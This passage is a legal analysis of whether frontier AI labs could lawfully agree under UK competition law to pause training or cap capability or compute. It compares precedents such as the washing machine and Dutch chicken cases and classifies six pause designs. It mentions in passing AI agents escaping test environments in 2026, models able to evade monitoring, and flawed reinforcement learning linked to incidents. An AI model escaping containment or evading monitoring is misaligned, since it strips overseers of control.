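The Commission also counted the expected cut in emissions, which CECED estimated at 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 17,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and 6,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide in 2010. The Commission valued carbon dioxide at €41 to €61 a tonne and the other two gases at several thousand euros a tonne, which makes the whole reduction worth roughly €230 million to €360 million. It concluded that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra cost of buying the machines, and that they would give users a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing.

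A lab would certainly quote that last remark, but the Commission didn't need it to reach its result, because buyers were saving money anyway. Between 77% and 96% of households owned a washing machine, depending on the country, so the people who paid more for machines were largely the same people who breathed cleaner air.

### Removing the worst products or the best ones

The manufacturers withdrew machines from the bottom of the range. They all had access to the technology for machines in class C or better, which did the same job with less electricity. A capability cap would remove products from the top of the range, or stop anyone from making them, and customers would have nothing better to buy instead. It would also weaken the labs' incentive to improve their models, whereas the Commission expected the earlier agreement to encourage better washing machines.

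The CMA's *Green agreements guidance*, a summary for businesses, lists agreements to phase out unsustainable products among those unlikely to raise concerns, while it lists "limitations on quality or innovation" among those very likely to be unlawful.

The labs could reply that a model capable of attacking hospitals is a bad product, however clever. This is a reasonable argument for a minimum safety standard that equally capable models can meet, but not for a limit on training compute, which also rules out large models that their developers can contain.

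Even a restriction by object can qualify for exemption. Sidley calls this settled law in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) and quotes the CMA's advice that parties to such agreements "should not automatically assume that they are prohibited". The difficulty for the labs would be producing evidence that their agreement qualifies.

### Proving a reduction in a small risk

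The CMA's *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (February 2023) explains how the CMA reads the four conditions, and the final version in October kept most of the content. The guidance is about environmental agreements, but much of its reasoning applies to section 9 generally. The draft counts reducing a product's harmful effects as a benefit if the market has failed to deal with them, so fewer AI accidents should also count as a benefit. The parties have to show that the benefit is objective, concrete and verifiable, and explain how likely it is and when it would arrive.

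Washing machine manufacturers could measure electricity, but nobody can measure a disaster that has not happened or be sure that a pause prevented it. Suppose the labs believe that their next models have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, and that a pause would reduce this to 0.4%. The pause would then prevent a disaster in one case out of 1,000. The CMA cites *GlaxoSmithKline* (2009), a judgment of the EU Court of Justice, for the rule that an agreement must be "sufficiently likely" to produce its benefits. If the claimed benefit is an averted disaster, the labs' own estimates put its likelihood too low to meet that test.

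The labs would do better to argue that the benefit is the lower risk itself. A sprinkler system benefits the owner of a building that never catches fire, and engineers can test how well it works. In the paroxetine case, the CMA could prove harm without showing that the cheaper drug would probably have arrived sooner. It would be odd for the law to count uncertain losses to customers but ignore uncertain gains. However, section 9 puts the burden of proof on the labs, and no UK court appears to have accepted this argument for a risk this small.

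The labs could first identify the work that the pause made possible, such as a new containment system, and then test it against the kinds of escape that happened in 2026. A fall from ten escapes in 1,000 trials to one would be concrete, verifiable evidence. Estimating the effect on real disasters would be much harder, because there is no record of such disasters and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. The labs would also have to show that the work lowered the risk permanently. If they resumed training after six months with the same safeguards, they might only have postponed a disaster by six months.

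The CMA's draft recommends repeating the calculation with different assumptions when benefits are uncertain, through sensitivity and scenario analysis. It does not require precise figures if the benefits are clearly large enough to offset the harm. The Commission's ratio of seven to one in *CECED* left plenty of room for error, and a lab would be in a similar position if its benefits still offset the harm under cautious assumptions.

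This arithmetic can make almost any reduction in risk look worthwhile if the disaster is large enough. Cutting the chance of a £10 trillion loss by one thousandth of a percentage point is worth £100 million on average. A court should therefore ask for evidence of both the size of the disaster and the change in its probability. A Dutch minister took a similar view in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, saying that long-term environmental benefits should count if it was sufficiently plausible that they would occur.

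### Chickens, card fees and the consumers who count

Even a proven benefit has to reach the right people. In the Netherlands, supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors planned to replace ordinary supermarket chicken with a "Chicken of Tomorrow". The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. Supermarkets sold 95% of the chicken Dutch consumers bought, so most shoppers would have lost the cheaper option.

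The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) surveyed more than 1,600 consumers. *Valuing Sustainability* (van der Veer, 2015) describes the method, conjoint analysis. Each person chose between imaginary products with different prices and welfare standards, and ACM used the choices to work out how much people would pay for each improvement. They would pay an extra 82 cents a kilo for all the improvements together, but these would cost €1.46 a kilo. That would leave consumers 64 cents a kilo worse off, and ACM concluded in January 2015 that the plan did not qualify for exemption. ACM's chairman, Chris Fonteijn, said in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* that consumers would pay more for sustainable chicken if they knew how farmers had produced it.

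When the European Commission exempted the washing machine agreement, it counted the benefit of cleaner air to everyone. The Dutch authority later counted the chickens' welfare only to the extent that shoppers valued it. The washing machine agreement would have passed the Dutch test too, because buyers saved money, but an AI pause might pass only the Commission's test.

UK law is closer to the Dutch approach. The relevant consumers are generally those who use the product covered by the agreement. According to the CMA, harm to them should not normally be offset against benefits to different consumers in another market. The draft cites the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Sainsbury's v Mastercard* (2020), a dispute about card fees. That judgment binds lower UK courts, while *CECED* is a decision they only have to consider.

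The outcome can depend on which consumers are counted. *The figures in this example are hypothetical.* Suppose a pause costs 10 million UK subscribers £90 million in delayed improvements, as in the earlier worked example, and a disaster would cost the UK £100 billion. If the damage fell evenly on about 70 million people, subscribers would bear a seventh of it.

| Cut in the chance of a disaster | Average benefit to everyone in the UK | Subscribers' share | Is it more than £90 million? |
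|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | £10 million | £1.4 million | No |
| 0.1 percentage points | £100 million | £14 million | Only if everyone counts |
| 1 percentage point | £1 billion | £143 million | Yes, even for subscribers alone |

The labs could try to widen the group of relevant consumers. The CMA's draft includes indirect users, such as people who buy from a business that uses AI. If almost everyone in the UK uses AI directly or indirectly, the relevant consumers are nearly the whole public, as they were for washing machines. But the labs would then also have to count those people's losses, which the £90 million excludes.

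Subscribers may also value other people's safety. The CMA gives the example of customers who pay more for furniture to avoid contributing to deforestation, and it expects evidence such as a survey. In the example above, each subscriber loses £1.50 a month. If a survey like the Dutch one showed that subscribers would give up more than that to protect the public, the benefit to them could be large enough without counting the benefit to anyone else.

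A survey might help the labs, since people often pay more than the average loss to insure against a disaster. But anyone would find it hard to put a value on a fall in risk from 0.5% to 0.4%. Van der Veer also pointed out that a test based on consumers' valuations favours causes they have heard of, and they may not have heard of a technical AI risk.

Protecting people in other countries would not make up for a shortfall in benefits to UK consumers. HSF Kramer explains that benefits may also arise abroad, but the benefits to UK consumers must outweigh the harm to them.

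### The exception for climate change

The CMA makes one exception to its usual rule about consumers, for agreements to combat climate change. Under its final Green Agreements Guidance, published on 12 October 2023, the parties to these agreements can count the climate benefits to all UK consumers. For example, if delivery companies agreed to switch to electric vans, they could count the value of lower carbon emissions to the whole UK public, even though only their customers paid higher prices. If a similar rule applied to AI safety, the pause in the middle row of the table would give consumers a fair share.

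According to Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements*, the CMA made the exception because of the size of the risk, the degree of public concern, and the UK's binding national and international commitments. A lab could argue that AI might also cause enormous harm and that the public is worried about it, but it would have more trouble pointing to similar commitments. The parties to a climate agreement must show that its benefits are in line with legally binding requirements or established targets, and UK law requires net zero emissions by 2050. Parliament has set no comparable target for how capable AI may become or how fast it may develop.

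An AI pause also falls outside the guidance, which covers only environmental agreements, not those with broader social aims such as better working conditions. The general guidance on agreements between competitors may apply to agreements of that kind, but it does not include the climate exception.

During the consultation, Cleary Gottlieb asked the CMA to widen the exception to all major environmental harm with worldwide effect, including biodiversity loss, and Clifford Chance (2023) asked it to cover environmental agreements generally. The CMA kept the exception limited to climate change. Since it declined to include even biodiversity loss, a lab should not assume that it would include AI.

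The CMA could still amend its guidance, *Environmental sustainability agreements* (2023), to cover AI. In March 2026 the guidance's web page listed no update since publication, so the CMA had not extended it to AI by then. Labs planning an agreement after that date would need to check for a newer version.

An extension would not remove the legal risk either. Clifford Chance warned that companies could face private claims because the legal test for which consumers are relevant might be narrower than the CMA's. A court hearing such a claim would have to follow the Supreme Court rather than the CMA's guidance.

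### The fear of pausing alone

To show that a pause was indispensable, the labs would have to prove that no less restrictive alternative would work as well. Their staff have said that no lab can slow down alone. The CMA recognises this kind of problem as a "first-mover disadvantage". Its draft gives the example of an industry that has developed a less polluting material, but no manufacturer will use the material alone because its products would become much more expensive than its rivals'. An agreement to switch together might be indispensable in that case.

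The Dutch authority rejected a similar argument about chicken because supermarkets had sold more sustainable kinds for years. Van der Veer found this unconvincing because those were niche products for shoppers who cared less about price, and a supermarket that replaced its cheapest chicken when its rivals did not could still lose many customers. The labs could make much the same argument about OpenAI's short pauses in 2026.

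Later events supported the authority's position. ACM's *Welfare of today’s chicken and that of the ‘Chicken of Tomorrow’* found that companies launched their own initiatives after the plan failed. By 2020, virtually all chicken in Dutch supermarkets came from birds kept in better conditions than the plan would have required, according to ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*. This is a good reason not to simply trust an industry's claim that no company can go first, although the publicity around the failed plan may have helped, and the case does not prove that companies can always manage without an agreement.

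Fear of losing customers can't justify an agreement by itself, because every cartel member has it. The labs would also have to explain why the market does not reward caution. The CMA says that if enough customers will pay for a sustainable product, companies should compete to supply it. A lab can win business by advertising that it protects its customers' own files, but it gets much less in return for delaying a model to protect strangers, so collective action is easier to justify for such delays. The Commission reasoned similarly in *CECED*, where it thought information campaigns would not be enough because buyers ignored the harm pollution did to other people.

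The Commission also considered an industry-wide target and an eco-label. With only a target, large retailers could have concentrated their orders on inefficient machines. An eco-label rewarded the best products but would not have removed the worst. The labs would face the same questions about alternatives as under *Ping*.

The labs would also have to justify the pause's scope and duration, because the CMA expects parties to consider both carefully for each restriction. Halting all large training runs would go too far if the danger came from only a few kinds. If the evaluators could finish their tests in two months, the labs would need another reason for the remaining four months of a six-month pause. They might say they needed the extra time to fix problems the tests found, but they would have to prove that too.

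### What the labs would still compete on

In *CECED* the manufacturers controlled nearly the whole market, but the Commission was satisfied that enough competition would remain. Major retailers said that price, brand and technical features could matter more to buyers than energy use. Manufacturers could choose how to reach the minimum standard, and companies outside the agreement could still sell machines that fell below it.

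Labs that paused would still compete on price, reliability and how well they adapted their existing models to customers' work. They would find it harder to argue that customers cared more about these things than about capability. But in its draft the CMA treats this condition as met if an agreement covers only some of the businesses in the market, so competition from open-weight developers would help the labs meet it. If a court defined the market as only the most capable models, and every company that made them had joined the agreement, the labs would have to rely on the remaining competition among themselves.

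A fixed end date would also help a pause qualify for exemption. According to HSF Kramer, the CMA accepts that even eliminating competition for a limited period need not prevent exemption if it has no impact after that period. This favours a six-month pause over a cap with no end date. A short pause could still have a lasting impact if a smaller lab ran out of money while waiting to release its next model.

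### Asking the CMA first

The washing machine manufacturers notified their agreement to the Commission in October 1997, and the Commission backdated the exemption to the date of notification. The labs would not have this advantage, because the UK has abolished its own notification system. The CMA does offer informal guidance on environmental agreements under what it calls an open-door policy, and it announced in a press release that its first response had gone to the Fairtrade Foundation.

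Companies that discuss an agreement with the CMA in advance, and deal with any concerns it raises, can expect it not to take enforcement action. If the CMA later investigates and finds an infringement, it will not fine them or seek to disqualify their directors, provided they did not withhold important information. The companies must keep reviewing the agreement, and Pinsent Masons notes that the CMA may withdraw its protection from fines if they do not adapt the agreement when the facts change.

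This policy is for environmental agreements, according to the CMA's *How to request informal guidance on environmental sustainability agreements*. A lab could still ask the CMA about a pause, but it could not count on the same protection. Even with an environmental agreement, customers could still sue for damages, because the CMA can make promises only about its own actions. The CMA also usually publishes a summary of the agreements it has considered, which could help those customers find agreements to sue over.

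## Six designs for a pause or cap, classified one by one

The labs would have to decide exactly what they were promising before lawyers could apply any of these cases. The best-developed plan for a coordinated pause is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines how US antitrust risk differs between versions of that plan.

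### The *Coordinated Pausing* plan

The plan has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
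5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

A model "fails" if it turns out to have the dangerous ability. The ban on publishing would need its own justification under Chapter I, because it also keeps knowledge from developers who never joined the agreement.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause. In the first, labs pause voluntarily under public pressure, and Felstead sees little antitrust risk because nobody has agreed to anything. In the second, the labs sign a contract with one another, which a US court might condemn per se (without considering any justification). In the third, each lab signs separately with the same auditor. Felstead thinks that this still works like a joint restriction, but that an independent auditor and objective tests would give the labs an arguable case for the "rule of reason", under which US courts weigh benefits to competition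 against harm. In the fourth, the law requires the pause, which changes the analysis because labs that obey a legal duty have not agreed among themselves to hold back.

US courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience of an arrangement, much as *Budapest Bank* requires experience before a court finds a restriction by object. But a restriction by object in the UK can still qualify for exemption under section 9, whereas an agreement that is illegal per se in the US has no defence.

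### A lab that pauses alone

Anthropic provided an example in November 2026. It delayed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text) by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. The law Amodei wants would make that wait 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

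Chapter I does not apply to a decision that a lab makes by itself, even if the lab announces it and others later do something similar. In *Wood Pulp*, the closest case, the Court of Justice refused to infer collusion from public announcements that had another plausible explanation. Without an agreement or concerted practice, there is no restriction to classify by object or effect, and the lab needs no exemption, however much customers lose.

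The November announcement told rivals more than Amodei's September essay had. Parekh reports that the delay runs from November to January, so a competitor could estimate when Anthropic's next big training run would start. A plausible innocent explanation is that Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its investors would want to know about such a delay. That explanation would be less convincing if a rival responded by announcing a delay of the same length.

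A conditional pledge is riskier. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* This comes closer to an offer than the six-week delay, although an expectation is weaker than a promise and Anthropic gave no date or duration. If rivals had clearly accepted, a claimant could have used *Cimenteries*, the cement case, to argue there was a concerted practice.

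OpenAI's charter contains an older pledge to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests that the promise to stop competing might count as unilateral, but that assistance presumably requires the other project's consent. That consent could also count as the agreement under UK law. One lab would then be giving up competition to help the leading project, which looks uncomfortably like the Irish beef plan.

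### A signed halt to training for six months

Suppose the leading labs sign a contract not to train any new frontier models for six months. The contract is plainly an agreement, and it restricts technical development and investment. The closest decided case is the Irish beef judgment, where processors with over 90% of the market agreed to cut capacity. The car emissions decision also helps a claimant because it treated a limit on product improvement as a restriction by object.

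The best argument for an object finding is that the contract replaces each lab's own decision about its next model with a joint one. Each lab gains assurance that the others will not overtake it. The contract also runs for a fixed period whether or not any model proves dangerous, so its terms are weak evidence that its purpose is safety.

The labs could reply that no authority has decided a case about competitors who all stay in business, keep selling their existing products and resume development on a known date. *Budapest Bank* makes this a respectable argument. A UK court would probably still find a restriction by object, because the harm from a bare promise among the main competitors to stop developing better products needs little further explanation.

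If the object finding failed, a claimant would have a good case on effects, helped by the labs' own statements that competitive pressure stops any of them from slowing alone. The labs' best answer might be that a halt would only delay progress. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an "overhang", meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Researchers could keep finding better training methods during the halt and use them all at once when it ended. Customers would then lose less, but the safety benefit would also shrink, and the labs would need that benefit for an exemption.

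Exemption is unlikely unless the labs can show what they would do with the six months. They could cite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which also asked for a six-month pause. Felstead notes that it attracted tens of thousands of signatures but no lab paused. This is some evidence that public appeals are not enough, but it does not show that halting all frontier training is the least restrictive alternative. Regulators may also doubt the claimed benefit, judging by the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

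### A ceiling on measured capability

Under a capability ceiling, labs could keep training but would promise not to build or release a model that scores above an agreed level. If they all commit to the same level, they have an agreement that limits how good their products can be, so the emissions decision is the closest case.

The argument for finding a restriction by object is stronger here than it was for diesel exhaust, because ability is one of the main things customers pay for and a ceiling could last indefinitely. The labs' reply, that the law was trying to encourage the improvements the car makers held back, is strongest if the ceiling covers only one hazardous ability. A general ceiling would probably be a restriction by object, but one limited to, say, the ability to evade monitoring might well not be.

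The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing it in public.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen. At a perplexity of 2, it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, known as pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

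Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expected further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

A court could not tell how severely a fixed numerical cap would restrict development without knowing how quickly models were improving. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). If labs set a limit 0.02 below the loss of the best current model, they would reach it after about eleven months at the old pace but in less than seven weeks at the new one.

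Comparing models from different labs is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models are equally uncertain about a sentence overall, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 20. The second model's loss per token would be half as large, so it would appear much closer to the limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for testing every lab. The labs would also have to agree on how to adjust for differences in token counts.

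Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The first drawback is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a loss limit would have stopped the less capable model first. The second is that a lab could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be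 infinite on any text containing a Z.

Kaplan's third objection is that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's view that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. If that is right, a limit on loss alone might increase the danger it was meant to reduce. The labs would then struggle to show under section 9 that the limit was indispensable, or even useful.

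Kaplan suggested tracking three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A ceiling on overall capability would restrict competition most, since customers buy the finished model. A ceiling on the ability to evade monitoring would restrict it least, since hardly any customers pay for that ability, provided labs could meet the ceiling without weakening the model in other ways. A limit on AI's role in AI research would not restrict finished products, but it would directly restrict how labs develop new ones.

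Overall capability is hard to measure precisely. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the highest score on its capability index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Its estimate for o3 is about 147, with a 90% confidence interval of 145.3 to 148.5. At 14 points a year, that interval covers nearly three months of progress, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a lab had to stop. The problem may be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

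Whether the labs would be adopting a limit jointly or separately is also open to dispute. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could adopt individually, but Pachocki, as quoted by Davidmanheim, wants "an industry standard" and asks developers to "jointly endeavour" to establish norms. If two labs chose the same unusual number after this public exchange, they would find it hard to argue that they had done so independently.

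A ceiling that holds models back would probably have harmful effects, while one set too high to constrain them would have no effect. A general ceiling is unlikely to qualify for exemption. Exemption is more likely if the ceiling covers a single hazard that evaluators can measure and the labs must review the limit when safeguards improve.

### A ceiling on training compute

A compute ceiling limits the compute used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities. It is easier to follow than a capability ceiling because a lab can calculate the compute for a training run before it starts, but may learn that a model exceeds a capability ceiling only after paying to train it.

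The agreement restricts investment as well as technical development. The beef judgment is still the closest case because the processors also agreed to limit their means of production. The emissions case supports the same conclusion because the car makers, too, limited quality indirectly.

The labs' best answer is that they could still compete to do more with the same compute. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every six months. After a year, a lab could train a model that would have required four times the ceiling at the start. The car makers, by contrast, had settled the two figures that together determined how much AdBlue a car could use on average. A court might therefore want to look at the effects of a compute ceiling before condemning it. The question is close, but a court is perhaps slightly more likely to find a restriction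 by object, because the labs would openly agree to cap investment in their main product.

The same room for competition weakens the safety case for the cap. In a June 2026 proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) used 10²⁵ training operations as part of its test for which developers should face safety duties, but noted that dangerous models might later need less compute. A threshold based on capability might then make more sense. The figure was not a maximum, and the test also required a developer to have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

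The effects of a compute ceiling depend largely on how quickly methods improve. Customers lose little if methods improve quickly, but if progress is slow, the loss could be large and would grow each year. The ceiling is unlikely to qualify for exemption because it also stops large models that their developers can contain and allows small ones that they can't. A temporary ceiling, kept while evaluators developed a better test, would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

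### One auditor for every lab

In the auditor version of *Coordinated Pausing*, each lab signs a contract with the same outside auditor, and no lab signs anything with a competitor. Each lab promises to pause certain work if its own model fails an evaluation or if the auditor reports that another lab's model has failed.

The separate contracts would probably not prevent a court from finding an agreement or concerted practice among the labs. Each lab's promise makes sense only if the others have made it too, and each lab would know that. The closest cases are the Court of Appeal's 2006 judgments on toys and replica football shirts, in which the court found that retailers had coordinated through a shared supplier. The comparison isn't exact, because those retailers passed on information about prices, while an auditor would pass on a test result. The auditor could also be liable, as the trade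 bodies were in the car recycling case.

The agreement restricts labs whose own models have passed. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are four labs, and each has an independent 10% chance of producing a failing model in any quarter. If each lab paused only after its own failure, its chance of pausing in a given quarter would be 10%. If any failure pauses all four, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The labs would have to justify the increase of 24 percentage points.

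They could argue that frontier models are similar, so a dangerous ability in one is a warning about the rest. This is a good argument, but if it is true, the problem is also smaller, because the 34% figure assumes that failures are independent. If similar models tend to fail together, the shared trigger adds fewer pauses to those the labs would have had anyway.

A claimant seeking an object finding would stress that one lab's failure also takes its rivals' better models off the market. The labs could reply that they agreed to slow development only if an independent expert finds a danger, which might never happen. Either side could win. The labs' case would be stronger if the pause covered only models likely to have the same dangerous ability, and weaker if one failed test stopped all frontier training.

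The effects depend on how often the alarm triggers a pause and how long each pause lasts. Under *Generics*, a claimant would need to show only that the agreement removed a realistic possibility of competition, so the labs could not win just by arguing that a pause was unlikely. They would have a reasonable argument for exemption because each pause would respond to a specific finding, and the investigation could produce evidence of what the pause achieved.

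### Release only after agreed safety tests

The last design leaves training alone. Labs agree on safety tests and promise not to release a frontier model until it has passed.

This is an agreement, and it restricts when finished products reach customers. Like the washing machine agreement, it sets a minimum standard, but the Commission found that the washing machine agreement restricted competition by object before exempting it. The Commission's decision not to pursue the German car makers' joint requirements for exhaust parts is more encouraging but has much less legal authority.

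The labs' best argument is that they would still compete on everything, including how quickly they passed the test. Customers would also learn something about safety that they can't easily find out for themselves. The best argument against them is that a test no large model can pass is a ban in practice. On the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel, one expert thought a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety concerns within existing US law, while another warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

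A court would probably not find a restriction by object if labs could realistically pass the tests. The effects would then depend largely on delay, including unplanned delay. Suppose one evaluator needs six weeks for each model and can test only one at a time. If four labs finish their models together, the last will wait 24 weeks for a result, and the order of the queue will decide who launches first. The labs could avoid much of this harm by approving several evaluators.

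A much less restrictive version already exists, in which each company writes its own policy instead of adopting a common test with a common pass mark. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish how they would evaluate and reduce severe risks, and that four more joined later. Twelve had published policies by December 2025.

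Release tests are the most likely of the six designs to be exempted, because many of the benefits go to the people who use the models. But they do nothing about a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or that a lab uses internally to build its successor. To cover those dangers, the labs would have to limit internal use too, which would bring the agreement closer to a halt in training.

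### How the designs compare

The table assumes that the parties include most of the leading labs and that the agreement has the required link to UK trade. All the classifications are inferences. Confidence, shown in brackets, is high where a different result would be surprising, medium where there is a serious argument the other way, and low where a court could easily reach either result.

| Design | Agreement? | Closest case | Restriction by object? | Harmful effects? | Exemption? |
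|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab pauses alone, with no conditions | No (high) | *Wood Pulp* | No (high) | None under Chapter I (high) | Not needed (high) |
| Signed six-month halt | Yes (high) | Irish beef | Probably (medium) | Probably (medium) | Unlikely (medium) |
| General capability ceiling | Yes (high) | Car emissions | Probably (medium) | Probably, if it holds models back (medium) | Unlikely (medium) |
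| Compute ceiling | Yes (high) | Irish beef | Slightly more likely than not (low) | Depends on how fast methods improve (low) | Unlikely (medium) |
| Shared auditor | Probably (medium) | Toys and football shirts | Could go either way (low) | Depends on how often labs pause (low) | Possible (low) |
| Release after agreed tests | Yes (high) | Washing machines | Probably not (medium) | Only if tests cause long delays (medium) | Possible, with the best prospects (low) |

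### Verification and penalties

A lab will hesitate to stop unless it can check that its rivals have stopped too. Anthropic wrote in its June essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. But Felstead argues that the features that make a pause work (commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for breaking the rules) also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

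A lab that pledges to pause only once an inspector has confirmed that two rivals have stopped can hardly claim that it decided independently. The more its pledge depends on proof about competitors, the weaker its defence that it acted alone.

Removing verification would not help much, however, for labs that have already signed an agreement. An unverified pause could still infringe the prohibition, and the labs would have less evidence for an exemption, because they would struggle to show that the pause reduced risk without proof that anyone had paused.

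The information that verification could reveal to competitors is a more serious concern. An inspector who confirms that a training run has stopped may also learn how large it was, what it was for and when the lab hopes to restart it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows one way to handle this. METR, an independent evaluator, had extensive access to Anthropic, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers.

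In a pause agreement, an evaluator could tell each lab only whether the others had complied. This protects competition because no lab would need to see another's training plans. It should also be enough for the agreement to work, provided the labs trust the evaluator's conclusion.

A prohibited agreement is void, so labs can rely on a financial penalty only if the pause is lawful. It also matters who receives the money. If a lab that exceeded a ceiling had to compensate its competitors, the payment would resemble the beef processors' levy, which discouraged processors from growing. A forfeited deposit that went to independent safety research would deter cheating without paying rivals, but a court would still have to decide whether the ceiling was lawful.

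### Features that narrow the restriction

The labs could improve the signed six-month halt considerably by starting it only after a specified danger appears, limiting how long it lasts, letting independent people make the decisions, keeping membership open and not exchanging commercial plans. With all five changes, the halt would be much closer to the auditor design, and a finding that it restricts competition by object would be uncertain instead of probable. Felstead recommends some similar limits for a possible US exemption, which would cover only restrictions linked to specific risks, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

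An objective trigger narrows the restriction most because the labs remain free to compete until the trigger is met. For example, the halt might begin only if a model escaped from a standard test environment in more than 1% of trials, and cover only models with similar abilities. The labs should choose the threshold before they know whose model will reach it. Otherwise, a lab could argue for a test that its rival is about to fail.

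An end date limits the harm, but it wouldn't by itself rebut a finding that the agreement restricts competition by object, since the time limits in the beef plan did not. An end date helps more with exemption. For example, a halt might end after eight weeks unless the evaluator found that the danger remained, and it could never last more than six months. The labs would then have to justify each extension with current evidence.

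Competitors should not decide when a pause ends, because they have commercial reasons to want it longer or shorter. A lab whose next model is ready will want to resume immediately, while one that is six months behind may raise new safety concerns to prolong the pause. An independent panel avoids that conflict only if its members have no stake in a lab and the labs can't replace them for decisions they dislike. Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's proposed limits provided a reasonable third party applies them, and note that he did not name one.

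Open membership means any developer can join on the same published terms, and nobody loses access to chips or customers by staying out. This reduces the risk that leading labs will use a safety rule against newcomers. The labs could also exempt small developers, perhaps with size thresholds like those in Anthropic's proposed legislation, so that start-ups don't have to pay for tests designed for much larger companies.

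Keeping commercial plans out of the arrangement is hard because measures of AI progress are often commercially useful. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes sharing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab allocates its compute. A rival would learn little about a lab's next product from past figures on human oversight but a great deal from a forecast of how much compute the lab will devote to its next training run, so labs should give such forecasts only to the evaluator.
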